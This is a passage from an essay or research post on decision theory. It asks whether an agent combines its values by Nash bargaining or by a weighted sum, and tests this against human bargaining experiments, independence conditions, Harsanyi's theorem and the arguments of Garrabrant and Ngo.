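The main false negative comes from an experiment with people. Nydegger and Owen (1974), in *Two-person bargaining*, tested Nash's conditions on thirty pairs of male students. Ten pairs had to agree on how to divide a dollar, and all ten split it equally. Another ten pairs bargained under a rule that one player could receive at most 60 cents, and they also split the dollar equally, as option-set independence requires. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would have given the restricted player 37.5 cents.

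The last ten pairs divided 60 poker chips, worth 2 cents each to one player and 1 cent each to the other. This is the dollar problem with both players' payoffs rescaled, so Nash's theory predicts 30 chips each, worth 60 cents and 30 cents. Nydegger and Owen expected that result, but all ten pairs gave 20 chips to the first player and 40 to the second, so both earned 40 cents. The pairs didn't maximise total earnings either, which would have meant giving every chip to the first player. Their split matches the max-min solution when utility is measured in money.

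Bargainers can equalise money only if they know what each other's payoffs are worth. In a 1979 experiment that Roth and Malouf review, pairs divided 100 lottery tickets, each giving a 1% chance of a prize. When both prizes were $1, the average split was equal. When the prizes were $1.25 and $3.75 and both players knew this, the player with the smaller prize received an average of about 35 more tickets. Equal expected winnings would have required a difference of 50. When each player knew only their own prize, the average difference almost disappeared.

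Roth and Malouf's 1982 experiment suggests a simpler explanation than scale invariance for that result under private information. Players divided chips, and in some games each chip the second player received left two fewer for the first. In those games, scale invariance requires 75 chips for the first player and 37.5 for the second. Both players could see this rescaling even when the cash value of the other's chips was secret, and with secret values they mostly agreed on roughly equal numbers of chips. The bargainers seem to have equalised whatever they could compare. The private prizes left the agreement unchanged because neither player could see the rescaling.

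The largest of these experiments had a similar result. Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, recruited 102 people in Paris and 108 in Tokyo. Pairs had five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens, whose eggs earned them real money, under 12 sets of conditions. When every hen laid one egg, 94 of 105 pairs divided the hens equally. When one participant's hens laid two eggs each, the most common agreement gave that participant 50 hens and the other 100, so their earnings were equal.

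The results supported most of Nash's other conditions. About 99% of the agreements used all 150 hens. Navarro and Veszteg tested option-set independence by taxing high earnings, which made some agreements unattainable. The tax generally had no significant effect when the usual agreement remained available. On average, the agreements were closest to "deal-me-out", a rule that gives both parties the same payoff unless one of them would do better without a deal. That party then receives its disagreement payoff and the other gets the rest.

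In a later experiment, reported in *On welfarism and scale invariance*, Navarro and Veszteg (2025) again found that scale invariance held when payoff information was private. In general, changing the zero point of the payoff scale did not affect agreements, but changing its units did.

These people were bargaining and still failed the test, so a learned agent that fails it may also be bargaining, by a rule that compares its values directly. Such a comparison might be easier within one network than between strangers, because the same computation can represent what each value gets. When the stakes for one side go up, a linear weighted sum gives that side more of the resource, but these bargainers gave it less. Adding utilities with very steep diminishing returns, equivalent to a negative ρ, would also give it less, so a shift in this direction can rule out a linear sum but doesn't prove that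 the agent bargains.

The experiments also rely on the assumption that people care only about their own money, which Navarro and Veszteg state as an auxiliary assumption. If participants also disliked unequal pay, doubling one person's eggs changed which agreements were equal, so it did more than rescale that person's utility. Nash's condition might then hold for their true utilities. The same doubt applies to any agent whose utilities the experimenter has measured incompletely.

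### Sensitivity and side payments

The earlier example of the indivisible item showed that scale invariance ignores differences in willingness to pay. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* gives a more extreme case, in which Alice and Bob divide a pile of tokens. The comments use 100 tokens, each worth a cent to Alice and $10 million to Bob. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both give them 50 tokens each. After rescaling, the problem looks the same whether Bob merely uses bigger numbers or really gains a billion times more from each token. Roth and Malouf similarly argue that a theory defined only in terms of utilities can't ignore the arbitrary features of utility functions without also ignoring some real features of the options.

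According to the post, the mistake is that the list of options omits payments between Alice and Bob. Bob could take all the tokens and pay Alice half of the billion dollars, which would leave both of them far better off. If the feasible set includes such payments and both parties value money linearly, the Nash solution maximises the total surplus and divides it equally. Alice's willingness to sell shows what a token is worth to her, so money reveals the difference between units and stakes.

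Commenters disputed whether an equal division would be fair. One argued that it ignores the value of Bob's ability to turn tokens into so much money. Another thought that a purely rational Alice shouldn't expect more than a dollar, the most she could earn from the tokens herself. The post's author answered that both parties are equally necessary for the surplus, since either could walk away. This dispute is about how to share the money and doesn't affect the point that Bob should have the tokens. But the reply does depend on both parties having something they can pay with. Nydegger and Owen did not allow side payments, and none of their pairs suggested them. With side payments, the player with the 2-cent chips could have taken all 60 and handed over half of the $1.20, leaving each player with 60 cents instead of 40.

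Side payments can also make a Nash bargainer fail the rescaling test. Suppose the agent can transfer a resource between its two values, and each unit is worth 1 unit of utility to either value. At c = 2, the agent can choose Z = (3.5, 14) and transfer 5.25 units to the first value, leaving both with 8.75. The Nash product is then about 76.6, compared with 60.5 for Y without a transfer and 68.1 with the best transfer. The agent therefore picks Z, as a weighted sum would. If the experimenter had only doubled the second value's utility scale, that value's utility from the resource would have doubled too, and the agent would have stayed with Y.

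Inside one agent, the side payment could be influence over later decisions. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* cites Andrew Critch's work on an agent that serves several people with different beliefs and shifts weight towards the interests of those who predict better. The post suggests that parties could trade such weights. To observe scale invariance in a Nash bargainer, an experimenter therefore has to isolate the menu from later choices in which the agent could compensate the value that loses out.

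## Adding and removing options

An agent that keeps picking Y when the stakes change could be a Nash bargainer, a Kalai–Smorodinsky bargainer or an adder that renormalises for each menu of options. Changing the menu can separate these three, but the results are easy to misread. A fixed weighted sum and the Nash solution with a fixed disagreement point both satisfy option-set independence. They score each option from its own utilities and from constants that stay the same on every menu, so a new option can win but cannot change the order of the old ones. If an agent switches from one old option to another when a new one is added, that counts against both rules, but it doesn't favour bargaining over adding.

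### Three conditions with one name

Economists usually call option-set independence "independence of irrelevant alternatives", a name that two other conditions share.

Nash's condition applies when the available options change but their utilities stay fixed. To satisfy it, an agent that picks Y from X, Y and Z must still pick Y when Z is removed.

Kenneth Arrow's condition, from the theory of voting, requires a group's ranking of any two options to depend only on how each voter ranks those two. It applies when the voters' preferences change and the options stay fixed. Weighted sums and the Nash solution both break it, because they use the strength of preferences as well as their order. If Y gave the second value 4 instead of 5.5, each value would still rank X, Y and Z as before. But Y's sum would fall to 9.5 and its product to 22, below the 10.5 and 24.5 that X and Z each score.

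For agents that choose with some randomness, Duncan Luce's condition requires the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options to be the same on every menu that contains both. Suppose an agent picks X and Z half the time each, and the experimenter adds a near-copy of Z. Under Luce's condition, the agent would now pick each option a third of the time. An agent that treats the two copies as one option would pick X half the time and each copy a quarter of the time, which breaks the condition even though its preferences haven't changed.

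For noisy agents, a weaker condition called regularity is a better test. It requires that adding an option never make an existing option more likely to be chosen. An adder whose weights vary at random from trial to trial still satisfies regularity, because on any one trial it either chooses the new option or chooses what it would have chosen without it.

### A useless option and an extreme one

The first menu has X = (7, 3.5), Y = (5.5, 5.5) and Z = (3.5, 7), with the disagreement point at (0, 0). Adding W = (0, 3.5), which neither value prefers to any other option, doesn't change the result under any of four rules. The equal-weighted sum and the Nash solution still select Y, because W's sum is 3.5 and its product is 0. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and the sum of shares of best gain also select Y, because each value's best gain is still 7.

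W does affect an agent that normalises by range, scoring each value from 0 for the worst outcome on the menu to 1 for the best. Without W, Y scores 0.57 for each value, a total of 1.14, while X and Z total 1 each, so the agent chooses Y. Adding W lowers the first value's worst outcome from 3.5 to 0. This doubles that value's range, so each unit of its utility counts half as much. The totals become 1.5 for Z, 1.36 for Y and 1 for X, and the agent switches to Z.

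A Nash bargainer could make the same switch, so the switch doesn't prove that the agent adds. Such a bargainer could treat each value's worst outcome on the menu as what that value gets without a deal. When W appears, its disagreement point moves from (3.5, 3.5) to (0, 3.5). The products are then 12.25 for Z and 11 for Y, so it switches to Z. The switch does show that the worst outcomes on the menu affect the agent's choice.

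If we replace W with V = (14, 0), the best gains become 14 for the first value and 7 for the second.

| Option | Utilities | Equal-weighted sum | Nash product | Smallest share of best gain | Sum of shares of best gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | (7, 3.5) | 10.5 | 24.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Y | (5.5, 5.5) | 11 | 30.25 | 0.39 | 1.18 |
| Z | (3.5, 7) | 10.5 | 24.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| V | (14, 0) | 14 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

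The four rules now make four different choices. The plain sum takes V, the Nash solution keeps Y, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution (in its version for finite menus, which maximises the smallest share) moves to X, and the normalised sum moves to Z. The last two both move because V raises the first value's maximum possible gain, so that its gain at Y is only 39% of that maximum. They move in opposite directions because the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution responds by giving the first value more, whereas the normalised sum gives each unit of the first value's utility less weight.

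Taking V doesn't violate option-set independence, because the condition covers only options that the agent doesn't choose. Refusing V is more informative, because an adder prefers V to Y whenever w_1/w_2 is above about 0.65, and its earlier choice of Y already requires a ratio of at least 0.75. An agent that picks Y both times is therefore not maximising any fixed weighted sum of these utilities. It could still be adding utilities with diminishing returns. For example, if each value's utility is the square root of the number in the table, the equal-weighted sum is 4.69 for Y and 3.74 for V.

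The experimenter also needs to know whether the agent can randomise. A gamble that gives V with probability 1/3 and Z otherwise has expected utilities of (7, 4.67) and a product of about 32.7, which is higher than Y's. A Nash bargainer that can commit to such a gamble will take it and end up with Z two-thirds of the time. An experimenter who sees only the final outcomes could mistake this for the normalised sum's move to Z.

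### Cutting off part of a line

Removing options can be just as informative. For the earlier agent that divides 10 units between its two values, every option (a, b) lies on the line a + b = 10. With a disagreement point of (0, 0), the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both pick (5, 5). If we remove every option that gives the second value more than 5, the Nash solution stays at (5, 5), which is still available. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to (6.67, 3.33), because the second value's best gain has dropped from 10 to 5 and the solution now requires a/10 = b/5.

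A Nash bargainer can move even further if its disagreement point depends on the menu. Suppose that without a deal, the agent flips a coin and follows whichever value wins. Before the cut, the values' favourites are (10, 0) and (0, 10), so the coin flip is worth (5, 5) on average. After the cut, the second value's favourite is (5, 5), so the coin flip is worth (7.5, 2.5). This point is already on the line, so no option improves on it for both values, and it is the Nash solution. A violation of option-set independence therefore counts against the Nash solution only if the experimenter can keep the no-deal outcome fixed.

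The evidence from people is mixed. Nydegger and Owen's 60-cent cap was a cut of this kind, and it did not change the equal split. But *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) cites an experiment by Duffy, Lebeau and Puzzello as evidence that people prefer something closer to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

Kalai and Smorodinsky objected that adding options can leave a party worse off under the Nash solution. *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem* (2017) gives an example in which extra options move the Nash outcome from (0.7, 0.7) to (0.8, 0.65), so the second party loses even though no options were removed. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, no party loses from extra options that leave everyone's best gain unchanged.

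### Weak independence

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution responds to unchosen options only when they change a value's best gain. Nakamura (2025) builds on this in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions*. Critics object that Nash's condition requires the same agreement even when removing options has greatly changed the balance of power between the parties. Nakamura's weak version applies only when the parties' best attainable utilities are equal to each other, both before and after the change. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* describes a similar condition that applies when the ratio between the best utilities stays the same, which is more practical for an agent whose values have different units.

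Nakamura proves that the weak condition, together with scale invariance, equal treatment of the parties, efficiency and continuity, leads to a family of generalised Nash products. In the simplest members of the family, the rule works like this:

- Divide each party's gain by its best attainable gain, to get its share.
- Raise the shares to exponents that sum to 1, and multiply them.
- Repeat this for every set of exponents on a permitted list, and score the option by the lowest result.

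If the list contains only equal exponents, the rule is the Nash solution. If it contains every possible set of exponents, the lowest result always puts all the weight on the smallest share, which gives the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Lists between these extremes give intermediate rules. On the menu with V, a rule with exponents from 0.4 to 0.6 scores Y at 0.52 and X at 0.50, so it keeps Y. A rule with exponents from 1/3 to 2/3 scores Y at 0.495 and moves to X. An agent that keeps Y may therefore only approximate the Nash solution.

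Adding W leaves both best gains at 7, so the weak condition applies and every rule in Nakamura's family must keep Y. A switch to Z therefore rules out the whole family. Adding V doubles the first value's best gain, so the condition no longer applies and each rule may change its choice.

Satisfying the weak condition isn't evidence of bargaining, because the sum of shares of best gain also meets all of Nakamura's requirements. *Rational Bargaining* derives that sum using a weak independence condition. Its other conditions, which include scale invariance and a ban on strictly preferring a gamble to every outcome it could produce, are incompatible with Nash's full condition. To derive the plain sum, the paper drops scale invariance and imposes full independence. An agent that adds values in this way can ignore their units or ignore unchosen options, but not both.

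### Decoys and compromises

Psychologists and marketing researchers have documented two ways that unchosen options affect people's choices. Suppose a person is torn between apartment A, which is close to work, and apartment B, which is near better schools. In the attraction effect, adding an apartment that is worse than B in both respects, but not worse than A in both, makes people more likely to choose B. In the compromise effect, the added apartment has even better schools than B but is even further from work. This makes B the middle option, and more people choose it.

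De Clippel and Eliaz (2012) showed in *Reason-based choice* that both effects could result from bargaining inside one person. Their model has two criteria, each of which only ranks the options. An option's score on a criterion is the number of available options it beats, and the person chooses the option whose lower score is highest. This is called the fallback solution because it can also be reached step by step. If no option ranks first on both criteria, the person looks for one in the top two on both, then in the top three, and so on.

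Under the fallback solution, X and Z tie because each beats the other on one criterion. If the experimenter adds a slightly worse version of X, such as (6, 3), X beats two options on the first criterion and one on the second, while Z beats none on the first and two on the second. X's lower count is now 1 and Z's is 0, so the agent picks X, which is the attraction effect. X and Y also tie when they are the only options, and adding Z makes Y the compromise. Y then beats one option on each criterion, while X and Z each come last on one, so the agent picks Y.

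De Clippel and Eliaz also found eight conditions on choices that hold exactly when some pair of rankings makes the fallback solution fit. An observer can check them without knowing the criteria. If the agent always picks the same option from a pair, that option must be better on both criteria. If the agent is willing to pick either, the criteria must disagree. When the criteria disagree about every pair among three options, the agent must settle on one of the three, and that option must lie between the others on both criteria. These inferences can contradict each other. For example, choices might imply that b lies between a and c, but also that d lies both between a and b and between b and c, which is impossible.

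The theory is attractive for testing a network whose utilities are unknown, but it makes an implausibly strong prediction about pairs of options. It predicts a tie between (7, 3.5) and (0.1, 3.6), however little the second value gains from the second option. An agent that responds to the size of gains and losses will fail this test whether it bargains or uses a weighted sum.

Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik (2026), in *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes*, study a rule that adds ranks instead. For each attribute, the worst option on the menu gets one point, the next worst gets two, and so on. The rule multiplies these points by the agent's attention to that attribute and adds them up for each option. An option's probability of being chosen is proportional to its total. With attention of 0.6 to the first value and 0.9 to the second, the agent picks X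 35% of the time, Z 40% of the time, and nothing the rest of the time. When (6, 3) is added to the menu, it picks X 30% of the time and Z 27.5%. Adding (6, 3) reverses the order of X and Z whenever the first value gets less attention than the second but more than half as much.

Basu Mallik and colleagues count this reversal as the attraction effect. But the probability of choosing X has fallen, so the result violates Luce's condition without violating regularity. It would not count under the stricter definition, which requires the favoured option to become more likely. An experimenter who finds an attraction effect in an agent should therefore report the options' probabilities as well as their order.

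The additive rule cannot produce the compromise effect. With X, Y and Z on the menu, the points are (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3). Y beats X only if the second value gets more attention, and beats Z only if the first does, so it cannot beat both. Basu Mallik and colleagues note that producing the effect would require a concave transformation of the points. Taking square roots gives Y 2.83 and the others 2.73 when attention is equal. Multiplying the points would also work, giving Y 4 and the others 3. De Clippel and Eliaz had already found that adding ranks produces attraction but not compromise. They also found that the fallback solution produces compromise but not attraction if it ignores dominated options when counting.

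An adder that normalises utilities by range also shows both effects, so they do not prove that an agent is bargaining. They would prove it only if adders used ranks, which always place Y exactly midway between X and Z. In utilities, Y is better for both values than an even gamble between X and Z. On a menu of X and Y, the range-normalising adder is indifferent, because each option is best for one value and worst for the other. When Z is added, Y wins by 1.14 to 1. The same adder is indifferent between X and Z until (6, 3) is added, when X wins by 1.13 to 1.

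Not all bargaining solutions produce these effects. Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2021), in *The Attraction and Compromise Effects in Bargaining*, note that the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both rule out attraction but make different predictions about compromise. In their experiments, pairs of people had to agree on one of two or three contracts, and received nothing otherwise. One game offered (40, 60) and (60, 40), and another added (80, 20). The original contracts both have a Nash product of 2,400 and the new one has 1,600, so adding it should make no difference to Nash bargainers. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, adding it breaks the tie in favour of (60, 40), the only contract that gives both parties at least two-thirds of their best gain.

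Galeotti and colleagues found significant attraction and compromise effects, but only under some conditions. Compromise effects appeared when the two original contracts were unequal to the same degree and the pair's conflict over them was not too strong. Attraction effects were weaker in those games, and both effects were harder to observe when a contract with equal earnings was available. Real bargainers can evidently show an attraction effect that neither of the best-known bargaining solutions allows.

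### Which pattern supports which rule

An experimenter has to rule out other causes before interpreting a switch in the agent's choice. One is that a new option can carry information. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a person politely leaves the last apple in a basket but takes one when there are two. Taking an apple is no longer impolite when another remains, so the person's utilities have changed along with the menu.

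A new option can also be a cue. If seeing V strengthens the first value, a Nash bargainer may move from Y to X, just as a Kalai–Smorodinsky bargainer would. One control is to show V but make it unavailable, for example by letting a delivery robot see a fast route that is closed. If the agent still moves to X, the move doesn't depend on V being feasible, and the cue is the most likely explanation. However, de Clippel and Eliaz mention that some decision-makers may be influenced by options they aspire to but cannot have.

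With those causes excluded, and with known utilities and no randomising, the results point to these rules:

| What the agent does | Rules that fit |
|---|---|
| Keeps Y after W, takes V | Fixed weighted sum |
| Keeps Y after both, stays at (5, 5) after the cut | Nash solution with a fixed disagreement point; max-min; some sums with diminishing returns |
| Keeps Y after W, moves to X after V and to (6.67, 3.33) after the cut | Kalai–Smorodinsky solution |
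| Keeps Y after W, moves to Z after V | Sum of shares of best gain |
| Moves to Z after W | Range-normalised sum; Nash solution with the worst outcomes as its disagreement point |
| Moves to (7.5, 2.5) after the cut | Nash solution with a coin flip as its disagreement point |
| Shows both attraction and compromise | Fallback solution; range-normalised sum |

Only the second row supports the Nash solution in its standard form. The rescaling tests can then rule out max-min and every sum in that row except the sum of logarithms.

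## Compromise options and coin flips

An adder that divides each value's gains by the largest gain on the menu passes the rescaling test, so an experimenter needs another way to tell it from a Nash bargainer. One way is to offer two extremes and a poor compromise, with the disagreement point at (0, 0):

(10, 0), (0, 10), (4, 4).

If the weights add up to 1, the extremes (10, 0) and (0, 10) score 10·w_1 and 10·w_2, and the compromise (4, 4) scores 4. At least one weight is 1/2 or more, so at least one extreme scores 5 or more, and no weighted sum picks the compromise. Normalising makes no difference, because the shares of the best gain add up to 1 for each extreme and 0.8 for the compromise. The Nash products are 0, 0 and 16, so the Nash solution picks the compromise, as do the Kalai–Smorodinsky and max-min solutions.

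The test only works if the compromise is worse than a gamble between the extremes. On the first menu, Y beats an even gamble between X and Z for both values, so some weighted sums pick it. On this menu, the even gamble is worth (5, 5), which is better for both values than the compromise at (4, 4). But a Nash bargainer that can randomise will also reject the compromise, because the gamble has a product of 25 and the compromise has a product of 16. If an agent takes each extreme about half the time, the experimenter therefore can't conclude that it is maximising a weighted sum.

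A more informative version replaces (4, 4) with (c, c) and raises c until the agent accepts the compromise. An equal-weighted adder accepts once c passes 5, and an adder with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 accepts once it passes 7. A Nash bargainer that can't randomise accepts any c above 0. An agent that adds the square roots of the two numbers in each option accepts once c passes 2.5. At c = 4, its totals are 3.16 for each extreme and 4 for the compromise, so it makes the same choice as the Nash bargainer.

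A very bad disagreement point can make a bargainer choose as a weighted-sum agent would. At (−10, −10), the Nash products are 20 × 10 = 200 for each extreme and 14 × 14 = 196 for the compromise, so the Nash solution is an extreme.

### Measuring one value at a time

The square-root adder shows that the experimenter must measure the utilities before running the test. Otherwise, as with the logarithms earlier, changing the utilities can turn one rule into another. The experimenter can measure them using gambles that each affect only one value.

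Suppose the experimenter holds the second value's outcome constant and offers a choice between a sure amount for the first value and an even chance of 1 or 9 units. The agent will be indifferent at a sure amount of 5 if the first value's utility is linear, 4 if it is the square root of the amount, and 3 if it is the logarithm. To measure a whole curve, the experimenter can set the worst outcome's utility at 0 and the best outcome's at 1. Any other outcome's utility is then the probability of the best outcome at which the agent is indifferent between that outcome and a gamble between the best and the worst.

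This measurement works whether the agent uses a weighted sum or bargains. When the second value's gain is fixed at g, a weighted sum ranks gambles by the first value's expected utility plus a constant, and the Nash solution ranks them by g times the first value's expected gain, so both give the same order. The experimenter has to keep g above zero, because every Nash product is 0 when g is 0.

The method rests on John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that if an agent's preferences between gambles obey four axioms, the agent acts as if it maximised the expected value of a utility function. That function is unique apart from its zero and unit. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, warn against reading too much into the theorem. Cubing every gamble's expected utility would represent the same preferences, although the cubes would not be expected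 values. Amartya Sen therefore objected that such utilities need not measure how strongly someone prefers something, or how well off they are. His objection matters for deciding what a society owes its members, but an experimenter who wants to predict an agent's choices needs only the utilities that govern its choices between gambles.

An agent may violate the axioms of expected utility even when only one value is at stake, and then no utility function describes its choices between gambles. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) evaluates language models on all four axioms: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. An experimenter should run such checks on single-value gambles first, because a failure there can't come from a conflict between values.

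### Four lotteries

Once the utilities are known, gambles over both values at once provide a sharper test. Take two sure options, P = (9, 1) and Q = (1, 9), and two gambles:

- N is a fair coin flip between P and Q.
- M is a fair coin flip between (9, 9) and (1, 1).

Both gambles give each value an even chance of 9 or 1. In N, one value gets 9 exactly when the other gets 1, while in M both get the same.

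A bargaining rule can treat gambles in two ways. An ex ante rule first works out each value's expected utility and then combines the results. An ex post rule combines the utilities in each possible outcome and then takes the expectation. For a weighted sum, the order makes no difference, but for a product it does:

| Option | Expected utilities | Equal-weighted sum | Ex ante Nash product | Ex post product |
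|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (9, 1) | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Q | (1, 9) | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| N | (5, 5) | 10 | 5 × 5 = 25 | ½·9 + ½·9 = 9 |
| M | (5, 5) | 10 | 5 × 5 = 25 | ½·81 + ½·1 = 41 |

The ex ante rule prefers N to both P and Q and is indifferent between N and M. The ex post rule is indifferent between P, Q and N and prefers M to all of them. A weighted sum with unequal weights may prefer P to Q, but it always scores N as the average of the two, so N can never score higher than both. It also always gives N and M the same score. The square-root adder, whose choices looked like a bargainer's on the compromise menu, gives all four options a score of 4.

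The gambles can show whether an agent uses the ex ante or the ex post product only if they correlate the two values' payoffs. If a separate coin decided each value's payoff, the ex post product would be (81 + 9 + 9 + 1)/4 = 25, the same as the ex ante product. *Fair Division of Lotteries* (2026) proves more generally that, when uncertain goods are allocated, ex ante and ex post Nash welfare are equal if the parties' utilities are independent.

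Several of these predictions are ties, which an agent can break in any way. Small bonuses remove the ties. Adding half a unit to each value in P and Q gives P+ = (9.5, 1.5) and Q+ = (1.5, 9.5). Every weighted sum now ranks at least one of them above N, while the ex ante Nash product is still higher for N, at 25 against 14.25. To test the ex post rule, the experimenter can add the same bonus to both outcomes of N. Every weighted sum then ranks the improved N above M, but the ex post product is still higher for M, at 41 against 14.25.

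An ex post product can favour a gamble that is worse in expectation for both values. Mongin and Pivato compare an even chance of (9, 81) or (81, 9) with an even chance of (25, 64) or (64, 25). The expectation for each value is 45 under the first gamble and 44.5 under the second. But the product is 729 in either outcome of the first and 1,600 in either outcome of the second, so the ex post product ranks the second higher.

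### Harsanyi's premises

The two comparisons, N with P and Q, and N with M, correspond to two premises of Harsanyi's theorem, the usual argument for adding. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, asked how a society should combine its members' preferences between gambles. As Mongin and Pivato set out his theorem, it has three premises:

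- Each member's preferences obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- So do the preferences of the observer who judges for society.
- If every member is indifferent between two gambles, the observer is too. If at least one member prefers the first gamble and none prefers the second, the observer prefers the first. (This is the Pareto principle.)

The observer's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant. The simpler version of the theorem described earlier uses only the part of the Pareto principle about indifference, which allows negative weights. The part about preference makes it possible to choose positive ones. (There is a reinforcement-learning counterpart, which comes up with the tests on trained policies.)

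For an agent with several values, the first premise is largely a matter of measurement, because the single-value gambles define each value's utility. The other two premises are substantive assumptions, and each of the two products violates one of them.

The ex ante Nash rule violates the second premise because it violates the axiom of independence. Under this axiom, an agent that likes A at least as much as B also likes a gamble between A and C at least as much as the same gamble with B in place of A. Suppose the agent likes P at least as much as Q. An even gamble between P and P is just P, and replacing one P with Q gives N, so the agent must like P at least as much as N. By the same argument, an agent that prefers Q must like Q at least as much as N. An agent that strictly prefers N to both P and Q therefore violates the axiom.

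The ex post product satisfies independence, because it is the expected value of a single utility function, u_1·u_2. But it violates the Pareto principle, because the agent isn't indifferent between N and M even though they have the same expected utility under both u_1 and u_2.

Peter Diamond objected to the second premise in 1967 with a case much like P and N. One policy gives person A a utility of 1 and person B nothing, whichever way a coin lands. The other lets the coin decide who gets the 1. Both policies have the same expected utility under an equal-weighted sum, but Diamond thought society should prefer the coin because it gives B "a fair shake". Harsanyi replied in 1975 that people should meet higher standards of rationality when acting for others than in their private affairs. According to *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023), Sen did not accept that higher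 standards had to include the independence axiom. The paper adds that Harsanyi's premises prevent society from being more risk-averse than its members. That complaint has little force against a test on one agent, because the utilities of its values come from its own choices.

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everybody assigns the same probabilities to events. Mongin and Pivato give an example in which two people both favour a risky policy because each thinks there is a 60% chance of the outcome in which they gain 20 and the other loses 10. Both expect to gain 8, but at least one is wrong about the odds. The theorem does not extend to such cases, and it may not apply to an agent whose values influence it through separate predictions.

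### Bargaining before or after the coin lands

The ex ante Nash rule depends on when the bargain takes place. For the earlier agent with a budget of 12 units, the Nash solution was (6, 3) when the second value cost twice as much as the first, and (3, 6) when the prices were swapped. If a fair coin determines which prices apply and the agent bargains after the coin lands, the average outcome is (4.5, 4.5). If it bargains beforehand, it can commit the whole budget to whichever value turns out to be cheaper. The outcome is then (12, 0) or (0, 12), and the average of (6, 6) is higher for both values.

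An equal-weighted adder would spend the whole budget on the cheaper value no matter when it was asked. In *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, Myerson (1981) proved that an efficient rule must be utilitarian, meaning that it must maximize a weighted sum of utilities, if planning ahead always gives the same expected utilities as waiting and then solving whichever problem arises. Myerson called this requirement a linearity condition. *Rational Bargaining* describes a scale-invariant version of it as a form of dynamic consistency.

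Myerson's second theorem uses a weaker condition, concavity, which lets planning ahead change the result as long as it lowers no party's expected payoff. Combined with efficiency and option-set independence, this leaves only utilitarian and egalitarian (equal-gain) rules. The Nash solution is consistent with concavity in the budget example, since both values gain from early bargaining, but in other problems one party would do better by waiting.

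An experimenter can use this by asking the agent for a plan before the coin lands and comparing it with what the agent chooses when asked only afterwards. If the agent plans to spend everything on the cheaper value but splits its spending evenly when asked afterwards, no fixed weighted sum explains both sets of choices, even with diminishing returns, because an adder's best plan is always to do what it would choose after the coin lands. If the agent spends everything on the cheaper value both times, it may be an adder, or a bargainer that made its plan before the experiment began.

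### Garrabrant's case against independence

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in the theory of agency, accepts that bargaining violates the independence axiom and concludes that rational agents don't have to obey it. He calls an agent geometrically rational if it ranks gambles by a geometric average of its values' expected utilities. This is the ex ante Nash product with the disagreement point at zero.

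In his example, a married couple are deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, and as Bob's preference is stronger, they would choose Boston. Then Bob learns that he has an 80% chance of a job in California, which he would like much more than either city and which Alice likes about as much as Boston. They will move to California if he gets the job. If he doesn't, they now plan to move to Atlanta, because Bob's interests have already done well in the plan as a whole. The following utilities, written as (Alice, Bob), fit the story, with California at (2, 10):

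| Choice | Expected utilities | Equal-weighted sum | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | (4, 2) | 6 | 8 |
| Boston | (2, 5) | 7 | 10 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | (2.4, 8.4) | 10.8 | 20.2 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | (2, 9) | 11 | 18 |

Adding the same chance of California to both options reverses the couple's preference, which violates independence. The Nash solution also fails Myerson's concavity condition here, because Bob expects 8.4 if they plan ahead and 9 if they wait, so he would rather wait. Garrabrant thinks it makes sense for a single person to treat different kinds of preference this way too.

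One reply is that the outcomes are badly described. If "Atlanta after the job fell through" is a different outcome from "Atlanta when there was never a job", a single utility function can rank Boston first in one case and Atlanta first in the other. This only partly rescues the axiom. With the utilities above, the couple's plan if the job falls through is Atlanta when the chance of the job was above 12.5% and Boston when it was lower, so the outcome would also have to include how likely the job had been. If outcomes can include that much, no choice could violate independence. The dependence on probability is useful to an experimenter because an adder's choice won't depend on how likely the job had been, even if its utilities take account of whether the job came through.

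Another critic argued that Bob should instead compensate Alice for living in the city he prefers, since both can end up better off if he more than makes up her loss. Garrabrant agreed that a couple who can transfer utility freely at a fixed rate should maximise the sum of their utilities and compensate each other afterwards, but he assumes that no efficient payment is available for a decision this large. The same issue arose with the tokens and poker chips.

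The most serious objection is dynamic inconsistency. If the job fell through and the couple bargained again, they would prefer Boston, so someone could charge them a penny to abandon their plan. Garrabrant answers that they would refuse, because they chose Atlanta as part of a policy and still count the California branch when they judge that policy. This avoids the loss, but it requires Bob to keep to the plan after he has lost the gamble.

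An experimenter can observe whether a trained agent keeps to such plans. Suppose N's coin flip has landed on P, and the experimenter offers another flip that reduces each value by half a unit. An adder with equal weights refuses, as does a Nash bargainer that sticks to its policy. A Nash bargainer that bargains afresh accepts, because the product is 4.5 × 4.5 = 20.25 for another flip and 9 for P. It will accept the same offer again after the next flip.

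### Ngo's argument about fairness between parts

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2025 that weighted averages are the wrong model for an agent built from several smaller ones. He imagines Alice and Bob, who each value cake linearly and want to merge into one agent that maximises a weighted average of their utilities. Whoever has the larger weight gets all the cake. If the weights are equal, the merged agent doesn't care who gets the cake, and the smallest incentive could lead it to give everything to one of them.

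Ngo concludes that a weighted average can't respect both sets of interests after the merger. Alice and Bob could toss a coin for control, but an expected-utility maximiser can't prefer the coin toss to both of its outcomes, and the loser would want to back out. He proposes that the parts bargain over decision procedures, such as one part cutting the cake and the other choosing a slice.

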